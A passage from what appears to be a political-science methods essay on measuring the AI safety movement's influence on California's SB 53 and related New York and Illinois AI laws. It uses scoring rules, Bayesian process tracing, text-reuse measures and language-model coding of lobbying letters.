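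Senator Scott Wiener was meanwhile working on a smaller bill, an early version of SB 53 that covered whistleblowers and CalCompute. On 9 July he announced amendments that made it "a broader effort to boost transparency", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. While the bill awaited Newsom's signature, Wiener's office described it in *What They Are Saying* as enacting the recommendations of experts whom Newsom himself had convened, which would have made a veto awkward for him.

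This sequence suggests that Wiener was waiting for the governor's experts to show what the governor would accept. The proposed federal ban on state AI laws could also explain the timing. The Senate removed it only eight days before Wiener announced the amendments, and until then he might reasonably have hesitated to work on rules that Congress could soon block.

SB 53 did not do what the veto message had asked for. Its strictest rules apply only to companies that have high revenue and train very large models, so it is open to the same objection that it ignores small and specialised models. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against using computing power as the only threshold. They had also advised against generic thresholds based on a company's characteristics, citing the small Chinese developer DeepSeek. A sponsor who followed the veto message and this advice literally would have written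 a bill that covered more developers.

The biggest change was in how much the law demanded. SB 53 did not impose liability for catastrophes or require audits, and late amendments cut its largest fine from \$10 million to \$1 million. Newsom may have come to accept thresholds based on size despite the experts' reservations, or the reasons in his message may not have been the ones that mattered most to him. In either case, a governor's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to what sponsors expected from him.

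Transformer reported that opponents who had warned about liability in 2024 now complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers. The industry may have had less to attack in SB 53 because the sponsors had already given up what it most disliked, so counting public attacks could understate its influence on the bill.

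### Two readings of the veto

The veto may have taught advocates to ask for less. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. If they asked for less only because they expected another veto, we would expect them to ask for more where their chances are better. SB 53's third sponsor, the Secure AI Project, supported mandatory audits in Illinois in 2026. This suggests that the group wanted more than SB 53 required, although it had not sponsored SB 1047 and may have decided to seek audits only after SB 53.

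The experts' report may also have persuaded some of the movement's supporters that governments should gather evidence about AI before settling on detailed rules. If so, SB 53 was closer to what advocates wanted than SB 1047's text suggests, and they lost less because of anticipated reactions.

On the other reading, SB 1047 made the lighter law possible. Newsom asked for the experts' report the month he vetoed the bill, and his veto message publicly committed him to some form of regulation. The model in *Structural Power and Public Policy* implies that such a commitment would have made a second veto more politically damaging. His earlier record also supports this reading. His executive order of September 2023, which predated SB 1047, directed state agencies to study AI's risks, including threats to critical infrastructure, but it was about what the state itself should do. A safety law for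 developers would have gone well beyond it.

After the governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI hacker house held an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). But the California Chamber of Commerce, in its statement on the veto, called efforts to promote AI safety critical and predicted that work on new standards would follow in 2025 (CalChamber, 2024). So even an opponent of the bill expected the subject to return. This doesn't show that the subject would have come up without SB 1047, because the bill had already drawn attention to it.

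Not all supporters saw SB 1047 as an opening bid. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a post by one of them, warned that it was probably the "most light touch bill that we were ever going to get". California passed a lighter bill, SB 53, within a year, and if SB 1047 helped make that possible, at least one of its keenest supporters did not foresee it.

Technical progress is a rival explanation for SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that models had improved rapidly since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown even between their draft and final reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published warnings that their models were close to being able to help novices with biological or other weapons. By the summer of 2025, Newsom had more of the evidence he had demanded. He might have responded to those warnings even if he had never seen SB 1047.

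Both readings are probably partly right. SB 1047 best explains why California had an expert report on frontier AI ready by June 2025, since Newsom ordered the report in response to the debate over that bill. The expectation of another veto best explains why the same senator left liability out of SB 53. Scoring each bill separately misjudges both, because it counts SB 1047 as a complete defeat even if that bill prepared the way for a law, and SB 53 as a nearly complete success even if its sponsors had given up much of what they wanted before they began.

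### Which traces survive

Abandoned options are the most useful evidence, and California offers an unusually good example. Wiener tried the stricter bill first, so its text shows what he and the sponsors were willing to fight for in 2024. In states that began with a transparency bill, advocates may have given up just as much without leaving an earlier text to compare with the law.

Early drafts help show what changed and when. The experts received more than 60 comments on their March draft, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. In their final report, they strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on computing power and discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. The report summarises the comments without saying who made them, but some respondents published their own, which a researcher could match to the changes.

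However, the March draft is an imperfect baseline, because reviewers with links to the movement may have shaped it before the public saw it. The report lists 24 outside reviewers of the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who had backed SB 1047, and Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown think tank built largely with movement money. The list also includes academics with no obvious link to the movement, and it shows who had access to the draft but not whose advice was taken.

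Internal memos could better distinguish the two readings. Evidence for the first reading would include a note from autumn 2024 in which a sponsor wrote that liability would bring another veto, or a list of provisions to bring back under a friendlier governor. The second reading would be much weaker if memos showed that the governor's staff had been planning rules for AI developers before February 2024. People rarely release such documents while the politicians concerned are still in office, and those who expect publication may write with that in mind.

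Positions stated before anyone had proposed a bill are easier to find. They are most useful when the speaker had no reason to expect legislation soon, because advocates who expect a bill may already be limiting their requests to what seems attainable. Articles and grant applications from before 2023 could show whether SB 53's sponsors already wanted liability and audits, at least for the sponsors that existed then and worked on catastrophic risk.

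Newsom's departure as governor of California in January 2027 will provide another chance to check this, because sponsors will then have to guess what a different governor would veto. If the groups behind SB 53 propose liability and audits again as soon as they expect a friendlier reception, their restraint in 2025 was probably strategic.

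## Comparing provisions on which the allies disagree

SB 53 settled many questions, including which companies must publish safety plans, how large the fines can be and which workers can report a danger without losing their jobs. The AI safety movement and its allies disagreed on some of them. A researcher can therefore split the law into provisions, record what each actor wanted from each one before legislators decided, and see who got what they wanted where they disagreed. The method comes from research on the European Union and international negotiations, but California's committee papers are detailed enough to try it on an AI law.

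Provisions on which the movement and a company agree reveal nothing about which of them mattered more. Suppose that legislators listen to only one of the two, and that this actor gets its way on 80% of provisions. If both want audits and audits pass, the result was 80% likely whichever actor had the influence. If only the movement wants audits and they pass, the result was 80% likely if legislators were listening to the movement and 20% likely if they were listening to the company. The odds then shift towards the movement by a factor of 4. If the two disagree on $n$ provisions and the movement wins $w$ of them, the odds shift by

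$$4^{w}\times 4^{-(n-w)} = 4^{2w-n}.$$

Winning three disputes out of four multiplies the odds by 16. Winning fifty provisions that both of them wanted multiplies the odds by 1.

Disputes show only how strong the allies are relative to each other. Two allies who each win half of their disputes could both be powerful, or both be irrelevant because legislators decide for other reasons. Enns makes a similar criticism of research on rich and poor Americans.

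### Scoring who came closest

Dür describes a scoring rule called paired comparisons, which Verschuren and Arts proposed in 2004. It takes every pair of actors and asks whose position was closer to the final decision. If $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the two positions and $Y$ is the outcome, actor $i$ scores

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |P_i - Y| < |P_j - Y| \\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } |P_i - Y| = |P_j - Y| \\ 0 & \text{if } |P_i - Y| > |P_j - Y| \end{cases}$$

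and the researcher adds up each actor's scores. (The inequality printed in Dür's article runs the other way, apparently by mistake, since his text describes a comparison of who came closer.) With $n$ actors there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The 65 entries on the list of SB 53's registered supporters and opponents would make 2,080 pairs for every provision, so in practice a researcher would have to group them.

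In an invented example, the movement wants a provision to be an 8 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, a supportive company wants a 5 and a trade association wants a 1. The outcome is a 4.

| Actor | Position | Distance from outcome | Paired score | Gain compared with no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Company | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Trade association | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The movement loses both of its comparisons and scores 0. But suppose that the law would have been a 1, exactly what the trade association wanted, if the movement had done nothing. The movement then moved the law by 3 points but still scores lower than the association. The rule penalises anyone with an extreme position, because it measures how close the result is to an actor's position and ignores how far the actor shifted it. Dür suspects that this is why Verschuren and Arts found that the United States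 had much less influence than the European Union and Japan when they scored the 1992 climate convention.

The problem is smaller if the measure includes a reversion point, which is the policy that would apply if the negotiations failed, usually the existing law. The last column of the table sets this point at 0 and shows how much closer the outcome was to each actor's position than having no law would have been. On this measure, the trade association correctly comes last. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall 2014) compared several such measures using simulations and European data, and found that results depend much more on whether researchers include a reversion point than on how they include it.

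However, the movement and the company now tie at 4. This is no accident. If $R$ is the reversion point and an actor wants a law at least as strict as the one that passes, its gain is

$$(P-R)-(P-Y) = Y-R,$$

which doesn't depend on $P$. Every supporter who wanted at least as much as they got receives the same score. To separate them, a researcher needs a different counterfactual for each, namely the law that would have passed without that actor. If the law would still have been a 4 without the company, the company had no influence, despite winning both of its comparisons. Verschuren and Arts's second step tries to deal with this by crediting an actor only when its success did not come from more powerful allies or outside events. For AI laws, that step is most of the work.

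The best evidence that somebody other than the supportive companies had influence is a provision that goes further than any of them wanted. In the example, the movement and the company had different ideals, but both wanted a stricter law than the 4 they got, so they were pushing in the same direction. If the law had come out at 6, the company would have wanted it weaker, and could hardly take credit for the part above its ideal of 5.

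### What changed in SB 53

Between July and September 2025, legislators removed SB 53's independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for its strictest rules, cut the maximum penalty and dropped contractors from its whistleblower protection. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for hearings on 16 July and 11 September, show that the history of these four apparent defeats for the movement is more complicated.

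| Provision | Text of 8 July | After the committee's July amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | None | \$100 million | \$500 million |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | \$10 million | \$1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

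The audits and the \$10 million penalty came from the committee's amendments, which Senator Wiener accepted, and were not in the text the sponsors had welcomed a week earlier. The sponsors had not publicly asked for audits. Encode AI praised the bill's rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, and the Secure AI Project's letter to the committee did not mention audits. The committee argued for audits by citing the governor's expert group and New York's RAISE Act, which had an audit requirement at the time.

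The result therefore depends on the starting point. The movement lost its audits relative to the committee's version but ended up where it began relative to the text of 8 July. Neither starting point is clearly right, since the sponsors may have left audits out of their text only because they expected resistance.

The change in penalties is also hard to score. The July version set a maximum of \$1 million for a company that knowingly created a serious danger, and \$10 million if it did so a second time. For an unknowing violation that created no danger, such as a late report, the maximum was \$10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix the problem. The final law has a single maximum of \$1 million, with the amount depending on how serious the violation is. This lowered the maximum for the worst repeat offenders but raised it a hundredfold for minor violations. In September, trade associations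 were still complaining that a company could pay \$1 million for "a possible paperwork error".

The first revenue threshold is the best-documented case of a company's proposal entering the bill. On 7 July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested exempting smaller developers and gave annual revenue of about \$100 million as one possible cut-off. Nine days later the committee adopted that figure and cited Anthropic as a source for it.

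The rise to \$500 million shows how badly the paired rule can mislead. The sponsors' text had no revenue test, Anthropic had mentioned a threshold of \$100 million, and the final threshold was \$500 million. Under the rule, Anthropic beats the sponsors because its position was closer to the outcome, even though legislators had moved the threshold to five times its figure.

Positions that an ally states after a decision can make it seem to have won more or less than it did. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published that June, recommended covering developers with more than \$500 million in revenue from AI, or more than \$1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. A researcher who relied on that document would conclude that SB 53 had given Anthropic the revenue threshold it wanted. But Anthropic also called in 2026 for penalties tied to a company's global revenue,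 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and from that the researcher would conclude that it had lost badly on fines. Both conclusions could be wrong, because Anthropic may have held neither view in 2025.

The higher revenue threshold may have mattered little in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above SB 53's computing threshold, all from xAI or OpenAI. Few companies with revenue between \$100 million and \$500 million are likely to train models that large. A researcher who gives every provision equal weight would count this change as heavily as the loss of audits.

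### Who asked for the amendments

According to the September analysis, Wiener narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but the analysis doesn't identify who sought each change. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff, who said they couldn't answer. His communications director said the discussions involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade association. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the newspaper then requested legislative records. It received letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, which the law allows the legislature to withhold.

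The letters are still useful. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations sent the committee a detailed list of objections to the 8 July text, and several of their requests closely match the final law.

| What the trade associations requested in July | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Do not define contractors as employees; a separate category could protect both | Removed protection for contractors altogether |
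| Do not let the Attorney General decide which developers the law covers | Left that decision to the Legislature |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional, or at least reckless | Exempted reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Accept existing model cards instead of new transparency reports | Kept the reports but let a model card serve as one |
| Exclude six kinds of harm or contribution from "catastrophic risk" | Excluded three of them |
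| Base the rules on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Kept a size test and raised it |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | Gave them no such period |

The close matches in the first five rows are better evidence of the associations' influence than a match with a general complaint about burdens would be. One of the three exclusions covers lawful activity by the federal government. Legislators added it just after the associations suggested something similar, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But others may have made the same request in private. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all announced partnerships with the Defense Department that July, so any of them might have wanted the exclusion.

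Legislators gave the associations more on contractors than their letter had asked for. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they might suffer if too many people could disclose confidential information. The letter therefore probably omits some of what the industry wanted.

Company size is the clearest case where the industry's written and private positions may have differed. The associations objected to a test based on size in both July and September, yet Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, reports that the lighter rules for companies below \$500 million came partly at the industry's request. Both could be true, because technology companies did not all want the same thing. In their own letter, the associations mentioned "competing viewpoints in industry"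 and warned legislators against giving some companies an advantage.

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. The final text includes a narrower provision that was absent in July. It lets a state agency accept compliance with federal rules or guidance that are at least as strict as California's, but not compliance with the European code. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the text, although the prospect of a national law could have given legislators the same idea.

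The bill left the Appropriations Committee on 29 August with amendments that, judging by Transformer's report, included the \$500 million threshold and the removal of audits. A second round of amendments, on 5 September, narrowed the whistleblower protections and limited the duty to report the theft of a model's weights to cases where somebody is hurt. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later.

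The amendments don't closely match what Anthropic said it wanted, which is some evidence against the idea that they were made to win its support. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that future rules should require more detail about safety tests and let regulators update them. The amendments had just simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. On both points the trade associations had asked for the opposite of what Anthropic now recommended, and they had largely got it. However, Anthropic published its recommendations when the text was almost certainly final and it had nothing to lose by asking for more, and it didn't mention the loss of audits. Its requests during its technical assistance would be much better evidence.

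The final vote in the Assembly was 59 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Given that margin, the amendments were probably meant more to secure Newsom's signature than to win votes, though nobody knows how the July version would have fared. If so, the trade associations may have succeeded because the governor already agreed with them.

### New York and Illinois

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in California. After the bill passed, OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future lobbied New York Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with it, San Francisco Public Press reports. Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53.

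OpenAI need not have changed its mind between California and New York, because it faced different alternatives to SB 53's wording. In California the alternative was no state law, while in New York it was a stricter bill that both houses had already passed. Coding OpenAI as "for" or "against" the wording makes sense only if the coding also records the alternative in each state.

Accounts of who won in New York differ. San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted the pressure and preserved its stronger provisions. CSIS found that the final version had lost its audits and whistleblower protections and adopted California's \$500 million threshold. The individual provisions show that each account is partly right. The industry won on those three, but the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's SB 53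 allows 15 days.

The 72-hour deadline is the most informative provision in the three states because it went further than the companies wanted. Anthropic had asked California to drop the same deadline from SB 1047, and OpenAI was lobbying for SB 53's text, so company support can't easily explain the deadline. The movement had backed it in SB 1047, so its survival is some evidence of the movement's influence, but Gounardes and Bores may have insisted on it for their own reasons.

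Copying from SB 53 also made parts of the RAISE Act stricter. According to CSIS, the final version added loss of control over an AI system to the risks it covers and lowered the number of deaths that count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Loss of control is one of the movement's central worries. If that addition was copied from SB 53, lobbying by OpenAI and its allies may have helped the movement get it.

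Audits are the provision that all three states considered. The actors' positions before each decision were as follows.

| | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Sponsors made no public demand for audits | Supported a bill that included them | Secure AI Project supported them |
| Anthropic | No stated position on audits | Criticised the bill | Backed the bill |
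| OpenAI | Lobbied against the bill | Lobbied for SB 53's text, without audits | Backed the bill |
| Trade associations | July letter came before audits were in the bill | Industry opposed audits | Several opposed audits |
| Result | No audits | No audits | Yearly audits from 2028 |

Audits survived only in Illinois, which was also the only one of the three where the two companies backed the bill. This is consistent with company support being decisive, but the movement was on the same side, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic's Mythos model had also changed the debate by then. A better test would be a state where the movement demanded audits, the companies backed the bill but opposed that requirement, and legislators had to choose between them.

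Anthropic's position on audits had also changed since 2024, when it objected to parts of SB 1047's audit system. Digital Applied (2026) describes Anthropic's June 2026 framework as requiring outside testing of the most powerful models. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from auditing whether a company follows its own safety plan, and a company could support either without the other. CSIS discusses both as third-party evaluation, so a researcher using its comparison to identify companies' positions would have to separate the two.

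Researchers can learn even less from this design about security officials and the public. The California committee's papers record no security agency's view on audits, and most pollsters ask whether people want AI regulated, not who should check a safety plan. AIPI did ask about several provisions separately in its 2024 poll on SB 1047. More polls like that, taken before legislators vote, would let researchers add the public to the comparison.

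### Few disputes and hidden positions

The design requires disputes between the movement and its allies, and SB 53 has very few. The revenue threshold is one, and cybersecurity may be another. The sponsors' text required developers to describe how they protect their models' weights, while CSIS found no security measures in Anthropic's proposal of July 2025. The final law kept the sponsors' requirement. But the omission doesn't show that Anthropic opposed it, and a company that protects its own weights has little reason to object. If both cases count, each side won one, and the formula above gives $4^{0} = 1$, which means the evidence favours neither.

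Allies also have reasons to hide their disagreements. Sponsors who need a company's endorsement won't publicize what they dislike about its requests, and a company that wants to look responsible will keep its objections private. The disputes that become public are probably those in which someone cared enough to risk the alliance. If companies go public only over the rules they will fight hardest to stop, they will win a large share of the visible disputes, and the researcher will overestimate their influence on other rules.

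The scores for whistleblower protection depend heavily on what Encode privately wanted. Encode co-sponsored the text that covered contractors. After the law passed, Gandhi defended the narrower version as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. Gandhi may have been making the best of a defeat. Oakland Privacy, an ally that had supported the early draft, called the final law "nowhere near good enough" if California never went further. If Encode wanted contractors covered all along, it and Oakland Privacy both lost, and each scores one half. If Encode privately preferred the narrower version, it scores 1 and Oakland Privacy scores 0. The rule about recording positions before the decision favours the first reading, but only because Encode publicly supported covering contractors.

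Bargaining across provisions causes a different problem, because a side may deliberately concede one provision to win another. Suppose incident reporting is worth 5 points to the movement and audits are worth 3, while avoiding incident reporting is worth 2 points to the company and avoiding audits is worth 6. They agree to require incident reporting but not audits. Counting provisions gives each side one win. But the movement gets 5 of its 8 points and the company gets 6 of its 8, whereas tossing a coin for each provision would have given each side an average of 4.

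Such deals also mean that provisions are not independent evidence. If one bargain settled ten provisions of SB 53 in the first week of September, they count as closer to one observation than ten, and multiplying by 4 for each win would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Comparing the same provision across many states would help, but states copy whole bills from each other, as the New York draft shows.

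### Letting language models read the letters

Coding the positions of dozens of groups on dozens of provisions takes a long time. Language models can do it cheaply, but they can also be consistently wrong. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested this on the European Commission's public consultation about its AI Act. They used 348 submissions from organisations and individuals who had also answered survey questions about their concerns. A Qwen model read each submission and rated, from 0 to 5, the respondent's concern about safety, their concern about rights and the importance they placed on AI systems being explainable.

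The model gave almost identical ratings in five runs, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But its ratings barely matched the survey answers from the same respondents, with correlations of 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. Checking only the agreement between runs would not have revealed this mismatch.

The mismatch also differed between kinds of organisation, which matters more for comparing allies than random error would. Business associations sounded about one standard deviation more concerned in their submissions than in their survey answers, while public authorities sounded 0.7 standard deviations less concerned. The difference for non-governmental organisations was small and could have been due to chance. In the invented example, suppose a model estimates the trade association's position as 3 instead of 1. The association's distance from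 the outcome then falls from 3 to 1, which ties it with the company and raises its paired score from 1 to 1.5, even though what it wanted and what it got have not changed.

The survey answers are also an imperfect standard. The model judged whether a text discussed safety risks, while respondents reported how worried they were, so some mismatch was inevitable. The study tested only one model, and determining whether a group opposes a particular clause may be easier than rating its general level of concern.

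California's letters are also easy to miscode. In September, the Chamber of Commerce and its partners complained that SB 53 "fails to adequately address the very real risks" of small but malicious models. Taken literally, this is a demand for a stricter law, but these groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In July, the Chamber of Progress objected to a threshold of \$100 million in computing costs, which had been in SB 1047 but was not in SB 53. A model, or a person in a hurry, could easily record a position on a provision that was never in the bill. Researchers would do better to have people code a sample of letters from each kind of organisation, using the dated text of the bill, and to check whether the model makes different errors for companies than for advocates.

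## Tracing decisions through documents and testimony

Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only the one in Illinois requires independent audits. Comparing positions can establish that the Secure AI Project wanted the audits and got them, but not that the group had anything to do with putting them in the bill. Finding that out takes process tracing, and the audit clause suits the method because it has at least three plausible origins:

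- Advocates proposed it to the sponsors of SB 315.
- OpenAI or Anthropic, which both backed the bill, proposed it or something close to it.
- Legislators or their staff borrowed it from another state. California's SB 1047 would have required audits in 2024, and in 2025 New York's legislature and a California committee both adopted audit requirements that did not survive.

Several of these could be partly true. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend listing such mixtures as separate hypotheses. For presidents who abandoned protectionist promises, for example, they list five: the president mainly wanted to serve voters, mainly wanted to get rich, or acted on one of three mixtures of the two motives. The Illinois list should likewise include the hypothesis that advocates proposed the audits and company support kept them in. Almost any document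 would fit the vaguer claim that advocates "mattered".

### What a claim has to survive

Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sets out four tests for a claim about a single case, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in what a researcher can conclude from finding, or not finding, a piece of evidence. The last column applies them to the claim that advocates originated the Illinois audits.

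| Test | Evidence found | Evidence missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Claim slightly stronger | Claim slightly weaker | Advocates met the bill's sponsors |
| Hoop | Claim still possible | Claim rejected | Advocates were proposing audits before the clause existed |
| Smoking gun | Claim confirmed | Claim somewhat weaker | An email in which a sponsor's aide accepts the advocates' draft clause |
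| Doubly decisive | Claim confirmed, rivals rejected | Claim rejected | A complete drafting file with the author of every proposal |

A hoop test can already narrow the third explanation. Copying California's and New York's enacted laws can't explain a clause that appears in neither, though copying earlier versions of the bills could.

Failing to find evidence counts against a claim only if the researcher would have expected to find it if the claim were true. Collier teaches the method partly with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog stays quiet while somebody takes a racehorse from its stable. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief, because it would have barked at a stranger.

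Failing to find an email is weaker evidence that advocates didn't originate a clause when the researcher may not see every email. Suppose that advocates who originate a clause leave an email about it 95% of the time, that a similar email exists 5% of the time when they didn't originate it, and that a researcher starts out 30% confident that they did. If the researcher reads the whole archive and finds nothing, that confidence should fall to about 2%. If any such email had only a 40% chance of reaching the researcher, it should fall only to 21%. California's legislature can withhold its members' correspondence, so an empty search there is weak evidence that a particular group didn't originate a clause.

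Fairfield and Charman would drop the named tests because evidence varies in strength by degree, not by type. They point out that Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with evidence that had a 20% chance of turning up if the claim was true and a 5% chance if it was false. Such evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true, which is useful but leaves a lot of doubt. The names still help in planning a search, as long as nobody treats a "smoking gun" as conclusive.

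### Putting numbers on a memo

Their alternative is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. For two rival claims $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is under one claim than under the other. Suppose that a researcher gives a 30% chance to the claim that advocates originated a clause, which is odds of 3 to 7. A dated memo then turns up in which the advocates set out the clause before it appeared in any draft. If such a memo is six times likelier when they originated the clause than when they didn't, the odds become 18 to 7, and the probability is

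$$\frac{18}{18+7} = 72\%.$$

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same memo would raise a sceptic's estimate from 10% to 40%, and that of someone who began at 50% to 86%. Fairfield and Charman suggest running the calculation from several starting estimates, or publishing only the ratio and letting readers supply their own.

The phrase "when they didn't" hides a more serious problem for anyone trying to separate advocates from companies, because it lumps all the rival explanations together. Here is the same memo with the rivals split up, again with invented numbers:

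| Who originated the clause | Probability before | Chance of such a memo | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 30% | 60% | 72% |
| A company working with them | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Legislative staff | 50% | 4% | 8% |

The memo is still six times likelier if advocates originated the clause than if somebody else did. It therefore makes advocates a more likely source, but almost entirely by making the staff a less likely one. The company remains exactly as likely as before, because advocates working with a company might well have written down an idea the company had given them. The memo is only 2.4 times likelier if the clause originated with advocates than if it originated with the company, so a researcher who wants to tell those two apart should look for other evidence, such as the company's first reaction to the clause.

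To combine several pieces of evidence, a researcher multiplies their ratios or adds their logarithms. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The memo's weight is about 8 decibels. They suggest treating about 30 as decisive, meaning the evidence is a thousand times more likely under one claim than under its rival. Four equally strong memos would reach that threshold, but only if each added new information. A memo, an email forwarding it and an interview with its author are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the researcher has to ask how surprising each would be to someone who already had the others.

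Nobody can know that a memo is six times more likely under one explanation than another, and Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary. They find the numbers more useful for locating disagreements. Two people who disagree about who deserves credit for the Illinois audits may find that they interpret every document the same way and differ only in how confident they already were that the movement was important.

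### Four questions about the audit clause

The claim that advocates supplied SB 315's audit clause passes a hoop test if their draft is older than the clause. The test is weak because audits had been in published bills since 2024, so an early draft would not prove that the idea came from its author. The most useful documents would be the first internal version of SB 315 that included audits and whatever the sponsors received in the weeks before it.

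Supporters of a bill routinely meet its sponsors, so a list of meetings doesn't show which supporter influenced the bill. The order of events is more useful. If the clause appeared after the sponsors had met the advocates but before either company had seen the bill, it would be hard to attribute the clause to the companies.

News coverage credited the late amendments to several parties, including the Secure AI Project and Anthropic. The amendments included a one-year delay to the audits and rules on who may carry them out. A company has a more obvious reason to want the delay. If the Secure AI Project asked for the rules on auditors and Anthropic asked for the delay, that would be consistent with advocates wanting the audits and a company making them less burdensome. Establishing who requested each amendment would require the letters or an aide willing to talk.

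*Whose wording did the sponsors use?* This is the most promising of the four, because wording is specific and drafts carry dates.

Clues that fit every explanation don't favor any one of them, even when there are several. Dür describes a well-known study in which Maria Green Cowles credited a business group, the European Round Table of Industrialists, with a causal role in the Single European Act. She relied on the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of its activity. Advocates in Illinois could probably show all three for the audits. But if alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model had moved everyone at once, the sponsors would also have been meeting advocates, adopting ideas like theirs and acting when the advocates were busiest.

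Judging by each side's public positions, the advocates are the most likely source of the idea. But legislative staff could have taken it from New York or California on their own, and no public document rules that out.

### Copied wording

Text-reuse methods search large numbers of documents for shared passages. A common approach cuts each text into overlapping sequences of words and divides the number of sequences found in both texts by the number found in either. For example, the invented clauses "shall retain an independent auditor each year" and "must retain an independent auditor each year" each contain five three-word sequences. Four of the six distinct sequences appear in both clauses, so the score is $4/6$, or 67%.

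Another approach compares characters. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a measure of this kind to find near-identical comments sent to American agencies about AI. If two texts have $m$ and $n$ characters, and the longest series of characters that occurs in the same order in both has length $L$, the similarity is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

They flagged any pair of texts more than 90% similar. That works for finding form letters but would miss most borrowing in legislation. If a bill's sponsor copied a 400-character clause word for word from a 4,000-character memo, comparing the clause with the whole memo would give a similarity of only $800/4{,}400$, or 18%. A researcher looking for the origin of a clause has to compare individual passages rather than whole documents.

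It is hard to tell why two texts match. Tran and colleagues reproduce two comments, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both say in almost the same words that AI companies took their work without consent. A shared template would explain this even if neither person had seen the other's comment.

Legislators also reuse text from earlier bills. New York's governor took most of her draft of the RAISE Act from California's SB 53, so a match between that draft and an Illinois bill may only mean that both came from California. A match between an advocate's memo and the Illinois audit clause could come from SB 1047, or from the audit text that a California committee published in July 2025. It could also come from a company's safety policy, if both the advocates and the legislators had read it.

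Shared stock legal phrases therefore prove little. Shared oddities are better evidence of copying, such as an unusual definition, a misnumbered cross-reference or a mistake that a careful drafter would have fixed. If the Illinois clause repeated an error found in one advocate's memo and in no earlier bill, it would be hard to believe that both came from a third text. The dates would then have to show that the memo came first, because advocates also copy from bills. A lack of shared wording proves little, since legislative lawyers often rewrite what they receive.

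### What witnesses are worth

Interviews can fill gaps that documents leave, but witnesses have interests and poor memories. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this person said X" instead of as X. The researcher then asks how likely the person would be to say X if each explanation were true.

If an advocacy group wrote a clause, there is perhaps a 90% chance that its head would say so. If the group only commented on somebody else's text, the chance that its head would claim to have written it might still be 60%, because donors like results and people remember their own work best. The claim is then 1.5 times as likely to be made if it is true, so it raises a 30% probability that the group wrote the clause to only 39%. A competing group that wants the same donors might be ten times as likely to say that the first group wrote the clause if that were true, so its statement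 would raise the same 30% to 81%.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, ranks witnesses on this principle when it evaluates policy organisations. From best to worst, its ranking is:

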